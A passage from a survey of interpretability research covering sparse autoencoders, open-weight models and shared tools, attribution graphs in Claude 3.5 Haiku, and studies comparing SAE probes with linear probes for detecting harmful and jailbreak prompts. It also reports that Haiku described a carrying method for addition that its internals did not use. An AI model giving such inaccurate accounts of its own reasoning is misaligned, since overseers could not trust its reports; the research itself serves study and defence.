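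The compute needed to train an SAE grows faster than its dictionary. If an SAE needs a certain number of examples of each feature to learn it, as Templeton and colleagues assume, then 83 times as many features require 83 times as much data and nearly 7,000 times as much compute. Gao and colleagues measured a slower increase in data, which would reduce the increase in compute to a factor of about 1,500, but they note that this trend can't continue indefinitely. Templeton and colleagues expected that finding every feature in every layer with their method would take much more compute than training Claude had. Both teams suggested SAEs with a mixture-of-experts design, in which each activation passes through only part of the dictionary.

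## What outside researchers could study with open models and released autoencoders (2021–2026)

Anthropic and OpenAI could train autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 because they own those models. Outsiders who pay to use such a model receive only text, sometimes with the probabilities of a few likely tokens. They cannot access the activations needed to train a probe, patch an attention head or add a steering vector, so they can use these methods only on models whose developers have published the weights.

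Researchers who have a model's weights on their own machine can read or change its calculations at any layer. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, point out that standard machine-learning software is better suited to training models than to studying their internals. They describe TransformerLens, a free library originally written by Neel Nanda, as a key tool for such experiments. It lets users store, alter or replace any activation while a model such as GPT-2 runs.

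### From GPT-2 to Pythia

For several years outside researchers mostly had GPT-2 to study. The research group EleutherAI released GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, in 2021 and GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion, in 2022. An international collaboration also released BLOOM that year, whose largest version has 176 billion parameters, about as many as GPT-3.

These models were less useful for studying how networks change with size or during training. If two models differ in both size and training text, a researcher can't tell which difference explains a result. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, therefore trained a series of models for research, in eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all on public text in the same order. They trained each size twice, once on the full collection of text and once with near-duplicates removed, for a total of 16 models.

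Each Pythia model came with 154 checkpoints, copies of its weights saved at different points in training. BLOOM came with 8, and OPT, a similar series from Meta, came with 2. Anyone can also reconstruct exactly which text a Pythia model was trained on between two checkpoints.

The team itself found that about 45% of the way through training, models with at least 2.8 billion parameters began to do better on tasks whose terms were common in the training text, while smaller models largely didn't. Researchers could have seen the difference between sizes from the finished models alone, but they needed the checkpoints to see when it arose.

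Pythia was small for its time. Its largest model took about 2 × 10²² FLOP to train, by the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. That is a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a month before Pythia.

### Open models with a trillion parameters

Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma then gave outsiders much more capable models, many of them small enough to run on a university's hardware. By 2026 the largest open models had passed a trillion parameters. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, with about 1 trillion, in January and Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion, in July.

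Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a quarter of its figure for GPT-4 and little more than 1% of its figure for Grok 4. Like MAI-Base-2, it is a mixture-of-experts model, so its parameter count makes it look closer to the largest closed models than its training compute does. (It is still far more capable than GPT-4, because training methods have improved.)

The design reduces computation but not memory, because different tokens use different parameters and the whole model has to be loaded. At two bytes per parameter, a trillion parameters take up 2 terabytes, which fills 25 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Compressing each parameter to half a byte reduces this to seven chips, still more than many academic groups can reserve for one experiment.

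Researchers can get around this by sharing one copy of the model. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a project based at Northeastern University with funding from the US National Science Foundation, keeps large open models running on its own computers. Researchers use the Python library NNsight to specify which activations to read or replace. The library sends these instructions to the server, which applies them while running the model and returns the results. The service has hosted models as large as Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights alone take up about 810 gigabytes.

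Remote access works well for activation patching, where the result may be a single score per prompt. It is less convenient for training an autoencoder, which needs billions of activations. Researchers are also limited to the models the service chooses to host, which can't include any whose weights are secret.

### Autoencoders as shared equipment

Open weights are enough for a probe or a steering vector, but an SAE takes further training. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, write that the high cost of a full set of SAEs had limited their use in research outside industry. (Lieberum had also worked on the Chinchilla study.)

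An outside researcher can train a single SAE. The residual stream of Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 numbers per token, so an SAE with 131,072 features has about 940 million parameters, a tenth as many as the model. But a researcher who wants to trace a computation from layer to layer needs SAEs in many places. Covering the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream in all 42 layers takes 126 SAEs with roughly 120 billion parameters in total, 13 times as many as the model. The training data for just one of these SAEs, the activations from 8 billion tokens, fill about 110 terabytes.

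Google DeepMind trained a set of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that other researchers could reuse, and released it as Gemma Scope in August 2024. The main release has more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million features in total, many of which probably overlap. Counting versions with different levels of sparsity, there are more than 2,000 SAEs. They cover every layer of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, but only three of the 46 layers of the 27-billion-parameter version. Training them took over 20% of GPT-3's training compute. Based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-3, that is at least 6 × 10²² FLOP, nearly three times what the largest Pythia model took.

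Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million entries for a single location in the model, while Gemma Scope spread a similar number over hundreds of locations. Gemma Scope's dictionaries for whole models can show how information moves between layers, but each has only 16,000 to 131,000 entries, so they will miss more of the rare concepts if Gemma is like Claude in this respect.

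Two months later, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) released a similar set for Llama 3.1 8B in *Llama Scope*. Most of the team worked at Fudan University in Shanghai, so covering every layer of a model, at least one of this size, no longer required a large company. They trained SAEs at three places in each of the 32 layers, plus transcoders, which imitate an MLP layer instead of rebuilding its output. They trained each in two dictionary sizes, for a total of 256 networks.

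The start-up Goodfire concentrated on chat models. Its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* (September 2024) describes an SAE for one layer of the chat version of Llama 3 8B. SAEs trained on ordinary web text or on a non-chat model found interesting features, but these didn't transfer as well to chat. Goodfire suspects that many features important to a chatbot's behaviour are active on the special tokens that structure a conversation, which ordinary text doesn't contain. The company later released an SAE for Llama 3.3 70B, which has nearly nine times as many parameters.

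Goodfire's first release also showed the drawback of relying on a company's website. The company filtered out many harmful features, which safety researchers could see only on request, and by February 2026 it had deprecated the demo and its programming interface. Researchers who download an SAE's weights can examine all its features and keep using it even if the company withdraws its online tools.

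Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) provides SAEs and transcoders for every layer of all sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It also includes tools for the chat versions. The team stored about 110 petabytes of data, five times as much as for the first Gemma Scope, and trained more than a trillion parameters, over 20 times the roughly 44 billion in all sizes of Gemma 3 combined. Later research, such as *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), builds on the release.

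Alibaba's Qwen team followed with *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which covers every layer of seven models from the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 series. The largest two are mixture-of-experts models with 30 and 35 billion parameters. Their residual streams have only 2,048 numbers per token, as many as the 1.7-billion-parameter model's, so an SAE with the same number of features is the same size for all three. The larger models may need more features, however, and the team trained some wider SAEs for them.

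The Qwen team used the SAEs on its own development problems. For example, when a model included Chinese in its answer to an English prompt, the researchers found a strongly active feature for Chinese text, and suppressing it removed the Chinese. But six of the seven models are base models, which haven't had the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that the tuned versions are more representative of real use and adds SAEs for three tuned models with up to 8 billion parameters.

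### Which models the shared tools cover

Many of these releases are available on Neuronpedia, a free website where anyone can look up a feature, see which texts activate it and use it to steer a model. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created it. In late November 2026 it listed 43 models, counting base and chat versions separately. Of these, 21 were Gemma, 12 were Qwen and 3 were Llama.

Llama 3.3 70B was the only model on the list known to have more than 32 billion parameters, though the list doesn't give the size of DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The list included no Kimi models. It still included GPT-2 small and the smallest Pythia model, along with two models from the Olmo 3 series. The Allen Institute for AI publishes training data and checkpoints for Olmo, as Biderman and colleagues did for Pythia, but the Olmo models are larger, with up to 32 billion parameters.

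Some models on the list have no SAEs, because Neuronpedia also hosts other tools, including descriptions of individual neurons. The list also covers only what is available, so it can't be used to estimate how many papers study each model. Still, Google and Alibaba supply more than three quarters of the models. If they stopped publishing weights, outsiders would have few current models with ready-made tools.

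Individuals have started to fill some of the gaps. Neuronpedia lists SAEs by the researcher David Chanin for Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and Olmo 3. It lists none from Google for Gemma 4, which Google released in April 2026.

### Two delays

Outside researchers have to wait for an open model that matches the closed ones. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the most capable open models had trailed the most capable closed models by an average of four months since January. Its estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The average gap on that index was 8 points. An earlier Epoch estimate was three months and 7 points.

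The delay also depends on what is measured. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, puts the delay on the same index at roughly three to seven months since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. It cautions that the underlying tests run models in simple, standardized setups instead of the software they were trained with. For cyber capabilities, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a delay of six to seven months as of October 2026.

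The second delay is the time until someone releases autoencoders for the open model:

| Open model | Released | Autoencoders | Released | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | June 2024 | Gemma Scope | August 2024 | 1–2 months |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | Llama Scope | October 2024 | 3 months |
| Gemma 3 | March 2025 | Gemma Scope 2 | December 2025 | 9 months |
| Qwen3 8B | April 2025 | Qwen-Scope | May 2026 | about 12 months |
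| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | February 2026 | Qwen-Scope | May 2026 | 2–3 months |

Researchers who use probes or steering vectors don't face this second delay. Others train their own SAEs. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026), published four months before Qwen-Scope, did this for selected layers of Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters.

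Adding the two delays for Qwen3.5 35B-A3B gives six or seven months, which understates the lag because Epoch AI's four months apply to the best open models, and those are much larger than the ones with released SAEs. In Epoch AI's table, the version that Alibaba hosts scores 145 on the index. OpenAI's closed model o3 had reached 147 by April 2025, ten months before Alibaba released the Qwen model and about 13 months before Qwen-Scope. By May 2026 the best closed models scored around 159.

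The 13-month figure is rough, because the Qwen model's score has an uncertainty range of 141 to 151 and because the SAEs are for the base model, while Epoch AI tested a tuned one. But the example shows why an outsider who relies on ready-made tools is likely to be further behind than the average gap between open and closed models suggests.

### What outsiders can't check

Published tools let other researchers test a developer's work. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured how well 44 released SAEs, including some that OpenAI had trained on GPT-2, reconstruct activations. Nobody outside OpenAI can do the same for its GPT-4 autoencoder, because that would require GPT-4's activations. Anthropic's results on Claude 3 Sonnet have the same limitation. Neuronpedia lists several Anthropic releases but no Claude model, so outsiders can try the company's methods on open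 models but cannot repeat its findings on Claude.

Even with open weights, some of the work is hard to repeat. Google and Alibaba trained their SAEs on text they haven't published. The Qwen team also left out unusually large activations, but *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* notes that the team didn't specify the exact threshold.

Developers release training checkpoints less often than finished weights. Outside researchers can use checkpoints to follow how a feature or circuit forms in Pythia or Olmo, but they have none for Claude or GPT-5. A mechanism they find in a small open model may also exist in a closed one, since similar features appear in different networks, but they can't inspect the closed model to check.

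Outside researchers also have to rely on developers to report their internal findings. A company may have a method that works better than any published one, or may have tried one that failed, without publishing either result. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* suggests that the US government may need a clearer picture of which companies do enough interpretability work on their most advanced systems. It considers requiring companies to disclose how they use interpretability to test models before release, but says this might not be enough to rank their efforts.

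## Attribution graphs in Claude 3.5 Haiku and in open models (2025–2026)

In March 2025 Anthropic published a method that traces how a model gets from one feature to another on a single prompt. A dictionary of features doesn't show these steps. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced other features and the output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method and tests it on an 18-layer research model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was Anthropic's lightweight production model at the time.

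### Replacing the MLP layers

SAE features are hard to connect from one layer to the next because an MLP lies between them. The MLP's neurons set negative sums to zero, so how much one feature affects another depends on what else is active.

A transcoder gets around this by standing in for the MLP. It has the same structure as an SAE, but learns to produce the MLP's output. For an MLP input x, it computes

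a = JumpReLU(W_enc x)
ŷ = W_dec a

where a lists the feature values and ŷ approximates the MLP's output. JumpReLU keeps a value if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Training minimizes ‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖² plus a penalty on active features.

Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one, so the approximation for layer ℓ is

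ŷ_ℓ = W_1→ℓ a₁ + W_2→ℓ a₂ + … + W_ℓ→ℓ a_ℓ

Cross-layer transcoders make the graphs shorter, because models often strengthen the same signal over several layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a seven-step chain of only Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder merged them into features in the first layer.

### Building a graph

For Haiku, Anthropic trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features across all layers. Simply swapping it in for the MLPs doesn't work well enough, because errors build up from layer to layer. In the 18-layer model, the best such replacement chose the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. (The test left out prompts that the original got wrong or answered with more than 80% confidence.)

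The researchers therefore build a separate replacement for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt, record its attention patterns (the weights each head gives to earlier tokens) and the numbers by which it rescales the residual stream, and hold these fixed in the replacement. For every layer and token, they add an error node that corrects the transcoder's error, so the replacement gives exactly the original's output on that prompt. The construction guarantees this match, so it isn't evidence that the two models work alike.

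Once the attention patterns are frozen, influence between features is linear. The influence of a source feature s on a target feature t is

A = a_s × w

where a_s is the value of the source, and w measures how strongly its output, carried along the residual stream and through the frozen attention heads, matches what the target reads. Suppose that a Texas feature has a value of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin". It contributes 2. If a feature for naming capitals contributes 1.8 and an error node −0.3, the total is 3.5, and the Austin feature is active if its threshold is lower than that.

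Even a short prompt can yield millions of connections. A pruning program adds up each node's influence on the output over all paths and keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of it. This typically leaves one node in 10 and one connection in 500. People then sort the remaining features into what Ameisen and colleagues call supernodes. In a prompt about the "National Digital Analytics Group", for example, three features that responded to different uses of the word "digital" could be grouped because only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym. The team tried to automate the grouping but found no method that covered all its cases.

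The finished graph is a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers turn a group of features up or down in that model and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have identified Texas as the state and then retrieved its capital, or it could have memorized the completion of a similar sentence.

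In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes the names of capitals. Both routes lead to features that promote "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues concluded that the model takes the two steps, alongside some shortcut reasoning.

The researchers then inhibited one group of features at a time in Haiku itself, setting each group to a negative multiple of its original value. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the capital-naming group mostly unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the capital-naming group made the model continue with something other than a capital.

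For the most convincing test, the researchers made a second graph for the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found the matching features for California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". That answer would not be expected if the model had only memorized a link from Dallas to Austin. Similar swaps worked with places that aren't US states, though some needed stronger changes.

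Some successful interventions are stronger evidence than others. Lindsey and colleagues hold the changed activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so some effects on features before that layer automatically agree with the graph. They treat changes in the model's output as the most important confirmation.

### Rhymes and sums

Haiku sometimes plans a rhyme before writing the line, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). Anthropic's researchers had expected it to write word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end of the line. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" there, the model wrote a line that led naturally to "habit". In 25 other poems, they injected features for "rabbit" or "green",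 and the line ended with the injected word 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed these features in the other poems, or the model may not always plan.

To add 36 and 59, Haiku uses parallel routes. One estimates that the sum is near 92, while another combines the 6 and the 9 to get a last digit of 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the 1, which did not appear in the graph.

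The feature that combines a 6 with a 9 also appeared in academic citations. In one, the model had to predict the year of a journal's volume 36, which was 1995 given the journal's starting date. Replacing the feature with one for 9 plus 9 changed the prediction to 1998. This is a good sign that the feature has a general role, since nobody chose it with citations in mind.

The work on addition also showed that feature labels can be unreliable. The researchers plotted each feature's response to all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, which led them to correct several labels they had based on ordinary text examples. For instance, they had thought the feature for 6 plus 9 represented any sum ending in 5. A label like "harmful request" cannot be checked this way, because no complete set of cases exists for it.

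### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published case studies come from that quarter, and even these studies capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

Part of what the graphs leave unexplained is in the error nodes, which represent what the transcoder fails to reconstruct. The Haiku transcoder had a reconstruction error of 21.7%, with 235 features active on an average token. The transcoder for the 18-layer model had a third as many features in total and 88 active on an average token, yet its error was only 11.5%. The two were trained differently, but the comparison suggests that the more capable model is harder to reconstruct. Unusual prompts are harder still. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware in scrambled spelling, it refused,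 but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph also leaves out why a head attended to a particular token. It shows only what information the head moved. For the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", it shows only that the model outputs "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier. Researchers had explained this behaviour with induction heads in 2021, and Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method is something of a step backwards in this respect. The method has the same limitation on multiple-choice questions, although the 2023 study of Chinchilla had found the heads that pick out the right letter.

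Ameisen and colleagues suggest extending the graphs to attention by splitting each attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at the token that attends and one at the token it attends to. The number of pairs is a problem, because with 235 active features at each token, a single head's attention score between two tokens would involve about 55,000 pairs. Several heads may also perform one function together, so studying them separately could be misleading.

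The graphs also include only active features, although inactive ones can matter. Haiku has features for being unable to answer. These are on by default, and features for familiar names turn them off. To explain why the model invents a fact, a researcher needs to know what turned them off. Lindsey and colleagues found this mechanism by comparing prompts about the basketball player Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin", so they needed a hunch about where to look.

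### Open tools and smaller models

Two months after the papers, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library for popular open-weight models, with a viewer on Neuronpedia. The library, *circuit-tracer*, computes a graph from existing per-layer or cross-layer transcoders, displays it, and lets users test it by changing feature values. Ameisen and colleagues say the same steps work even with a model's own neurons.

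Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one H100, a widely used AI chip. Training one with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,800 hours. The larger model has 4.5 times as many parameters, but its transcoder would take about 18 times as long to train because the estimate also assumes more features and more training text.

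Goodfire independently replicated circuit tracing on a much smaller network, GPT-2 small. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features. Goodfire tested it on prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where the model should continue with a later year. Other researchers had already identified neurons in GPT-2 small that promote years after the starting year and suppress earlier ones.

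Goodfire found features that promote larger numbers, but they didn't match those neurons well. One of the most influential features favoured high numbers almost regardless of the starting year, so it could promote 62 even when the starting year was 90. Another was active only for starting years between 6 and 14. The transcoder may be dividing one general mechanism into many special cases, which would make that mechanism harder to recognize from the graph of a single prompt. The replication supports the claim that the method finds relevant, readable features more strongly than it supports the claim that these are the parts the model uses.

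Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, extended the method to images. They trained a transcoder for each of the 34 layers in the language part of Gemma 3 4B, which receives an image as 256 tokens from a separate vision network. To interpret features active on those tokens, they mapped which regions of the image the vision network attended to. Human experts then assembled the circuits. Features that combined how something looks with what it means appeared only in the higher layers. One case study traced why the model miscounts the fingers on a six-fingered hand.

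The graphs start after the vision network, so they don't explain how the model recognizes shapes. Yang and colleagues also ran their interventions on the replacement model and judged the results by eye. Such tests can confirm that the graph describes the replacement, but Anthropic's tests on the original model are stronger evidence.

### Shortcuts inside the transcoder

A cross-layer transcoder can reproduce every MLP output and still get the mechanism wrong. Suppose a model's first layer turns A into B, and its second layer turns B into C. Separate transcoders for the two layers need two active features. A cross-layer transcoder can use a single feature that detects A and writes B to the first layer's output and C to the second's. This reconstruction is just as accurate with half as many active features, so training favours it. The graph then shows A leading directly to C. Removing B would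 prevent C in the original model but not in the replacement model.

Georg Lange and colleagues raised the objection in a 2026 post titled *Cross-layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits*. Ameisen and colleagues had already described a possible case in the Copenhagen example. The per-layer graph showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the two reinforced each other. The cross-layer graph had merged the Copenhagen features and didn't show this exchange. If the exchange also happens in the model, the shorter cross-layer graph misrepresents the model's computation.

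Interventions protect only partly against errors in the graph. The California swap is strong evidence that the Texas step is real, but researchers can run such a test only on steps that appear in the graph, so they won't know to test one that the transcoder has skipped. For a broader check, they can make the same change in the replacement model and the original model and compare the effects. Ameisen and colleagues found that the effects were reasonably similar one layer later but diverged considerably over more layers. Larger dictionaries didn't help, and some results got slightly worse.

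Later designs have mainly improved the reconstruction. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained transcoders for Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 36 layers, and published the weights of one. Their method allows exactly 360 active features per token, and the distribution of these features over the layers is learned during training. The reconstruction error was 27.1%, compared with 32.2% for a JumpReLU version that used 452 features. On 100 prompts, 62% of the prompt's influence on the answer ran through features without passing through an error node, compared with 59% for the JumpReLU version.

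These scores don't settle the objection, because a shortcut through a feature counts as explained. The distribution of features suggests that the incentive remains. An average token activated 13.8 features in the third layer, although that layer is easy to reconstruct, and 0.9 in the last. Zhuo and colleagues relate the high number to Lange and colleagues' observation that early features can write to all later layers with little extra penalty. They attribute the low number to earlier features, which partly reconstruct the last layers' outputs.

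Per-layer transcoders can't take this kind of shortcut, but they leave more unexplained. On one example prompt in Anthropic's 18-layer model, 37% of the influence bypassed the error nodes with per-layer transcoders, compared with 61% with a cross-layer transcoder. Researchers may have to choose between a graph with more gaps and one that hides some of the model's steps.

### How much of a production model this explains

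Anthropic published its study five months after releasing Haiku, a short delay for such detailed work. But Haiku was the lightweight model in its family, and Anthropic had already released the more capable Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can write out long chains of reasoning before it answers.

Each graph explains the choice of one token. Lindsey and colleagues write that a trained person can usually understand the overall picture in one or two hours, and that testing it takes more time. At that rate, a 500-token answer would take 500 to 1,000 hours to trace in full, even if the method worked on every token. Many tokens are too predictable to be worth tracing, but Anthropic acknowledges that reasoning chains thousands of words long will need a better method, and perhaps AI help in reading the graphs.

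Graphs of separate prompts are also hard to combine into a general account. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Different features promoted the same word in different contexts, and they became more specific as the dictionary grew. The features traced in one prompt therefore may not be involved in the next.

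The transcoder itself also takes more computation as models grow. A cross-layer transcoder needs a set of output weights for every pair of an earlier and a later layer, so doubling the number of layers roughly quadruples the number of these sets. With 32,768 features per layer, the transcoder for Qwen3-8B-Base has about 94 billion parameters, more than 11 times as many as the model. Zhuo and colleagues found that doubling the number of features cut the error by about 11%. If that trend continued, halving the error would take about 76 times as many features. They write that the computation required kept them from training larger versions.

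For now, the graphs are better for finding an unexpected mechanism than for ruling one out. Lindsey and colleagues warn that a safety audit using their method would very likely miss important computations. An audit that found nothing wrong would be only modest evidence that the model was safe.

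## Weak results on practical tasks and the dispute over aims (2025–2026)

By early 2025 researchers had found readable features in production models and had changed those models' output, but they had rarely shown that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) outperform simpler tools on practical tasks. Several teams then tested this, mostly by comparing SAEs with linear probes, a much older method that needs little compute.

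### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, whose team had built Gemma Scope, reported trying to detect prompts that ask for something harmful. They used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and 4,046 training prompts. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, text meant to trick a model into complying. Some harmless prompts contained a harmful request but asked only how many words it had. The main test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and disguises missing from the training set.

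The researchers had expected SAEs to do well on these new prompts. An ordinary probe uses every number in the residual stream, so it can pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples. A probe limited to a few readable features seemed more likely to rely on the differences that matter.

They scored each probe by how often it ranks a harmful prompt above a harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training prompts and 0.999 on the new ones. Single SAE features couldn't fit even the training prompts. Combinations of about 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse on the new prompts. Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap.

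The team also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations instead of the activations themselves. With the original Gemma Scope SAEs, this lowered the score by less than 0.002 on unseen prompts of the familiar kind, but by 0.048 on the new kind. The SAEs had apparently lost information that mattered mainly in unusual cases.

Smith and colleagues couldn't tell whether the SAEs had missed the model's concept of harmful intent or the model has no single such concept. Either way, someone who needs a detector has the same problem. The study and other groups' negative results on steering and on removing knowledge from models led the team to give SAE research lower priority, though it kept SAEs as a tool. Linear probes have since gone into production systems.

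### A comparison on 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs on 113 tasks, from recognizing front-page headlines to telling whether an athlete plays basketball, since any single task might have been a bad match for SAEs. They simulated a researcher who tries several probing methods, picks the one that does best on validation data, and measures it on test data. They then added SAE probes to the five ordinary methods and checked whether the final result improved. This avoids the common mistake of trying many SAEs and reporting the one with the best test score, which gives SAEs an advantage just from the number of attempts.

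With plenty of training data, the simulated researcher chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average result got slightly worse. Kantamneni and colleagues then made the tasks harder in ways that might favour SAEs, by cutting the training data to as few as two examples, making one class as rare as 5%, or mislabelling up to half of the examples. SAEs brought no meaningful average gain in any of these conditions. On eight datasets with altered test prompts, such as translations, ordinary logistic regression generally did better than SAE probes.

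One of these tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". A single SAE feature scored 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French ones, and it did not activate on the French phrase. Its automatic label, "mentions of living rooms", was therefore too broad.

In 2024, Anthropic researchers reported a small advantage for SAEs on a task about the misuse of biology. They used each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt instead of its value at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of datasets on which SAEs won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% when they also gave the ordinary probes a good way to combine tokens. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they write that the SAEs' advantage repeatedly shrank in this way, although they had wanted SAEs to win.

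The two studies aren't fully independent, because Neel Nanda was a senior author of both and both relied mainly on Gemma Scope. However, Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their core results on Llama 3.1 8B with another team's SAEs. Neither study used a model with more than 9 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence on whether SAEs become more useful as models grow.

### Readable features in random networks

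Probing tests whether SAE features are useful, but researchers more often used automatic scores for how easy the features are to explain. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) showed in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that a good score can mean little. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights.

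A language model then wrote explanations for 100 features per SAE. To score each explanation, it read texts with certain tokens marked and judged from the explanation alone whether these were the tokens that activate the feature. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Random versions of the smallest model scored noticeably lower than the trained one, and Bricken and colleagues had also found a clear difference in their one-layer model. A check that works on a small network may therefore fail on a larger one.

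A random network can produce readable features because it still receives meaningful text. Suppose that an input x is a sum of a few feature directions, x = Dz, where z lists the feature values and is mostly zeros. Multiplying it by any matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed, but the same few features are active, so a feature for the word "cat" can survive a layer that has learned nothing about cats. Heap and colleagues found some support for this explanation in toy models. They also found signs that random layers may make their inputs sparser, but they didn't establish which effect matters more.

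The result undermines the use of average explanation scores as evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned. Heap and colleagues note that SAEs may still find more in trained models than in random ones. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as expected of more abstract features, while in random models they stayed tied to one or a few. The result also doesn't apply to intervention experiments, which test the model's behaviour rather than how easy its features are to describe. In one such experiment, Anthropic's researchers replaced Texas with California inside Claude 3.5 Haiku and got "Sacramento".

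Reconstruction scores have a similar weakness. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four SAE designs on artificial data with known features. Three recovered only 7–9% of the features, although they explained about 71% of the variance. Templeton and colleagues had reported explained variance of at least 65% for Claude 3 Sonnet. Real activations may be easier or harder for SAEs than the artificial data, but a figure like that does not by itself show that the features are correct.

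### SAEs for finding unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that SAEs may be worse for acting on known concepts but are especially good for discovering unknown ones. A researcher who trains a probe, by contrast, already knows what to look for. They argue that this difference explains the conflicting results.

Smith and colleagues found an example of this in their own study. One of the SAE features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. They corrected this and other formatting differences before running the comparison, so the linear probe benefited from the use of the SAE.

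Kantamneni and colleagues made similar discoveries. One SAE feature seemed to respond to ungrammatical text, but it often didn't match the labels of a well-known grammar dataset. They had three language models judge 1,000 sentences from the dataset, and the majority vote differed from the label for 25% of them. Another feature responded mainly to punctuation, and it separated AI-written from human text because the AI texts more often ended in a full stop.

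They then showed that logistic regression could have led them to both problems. For the second, they ran the ordinary classifier on 2.8 million tokens of other text and found it was most active on punctuation. This weakens the claim that SAEs are necessary, but the researchers had first used SAEs to find both problems, and a known problem is easier to find by another method. The published examples favour Peng and colleagues' distinction, but most of those examples are successes, and nobody knows how many problems the same searches missed.

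### Amodei's goal for 2027

The negative results appeared just as Dario Amodei was calling for more investment. In an April 2025 essay, he described a race between interpretability and model intelligence. He thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and considered it basically unacceptable to deploy them without a better understanding of how they work. He wrote that Anthropic aimed to get to "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

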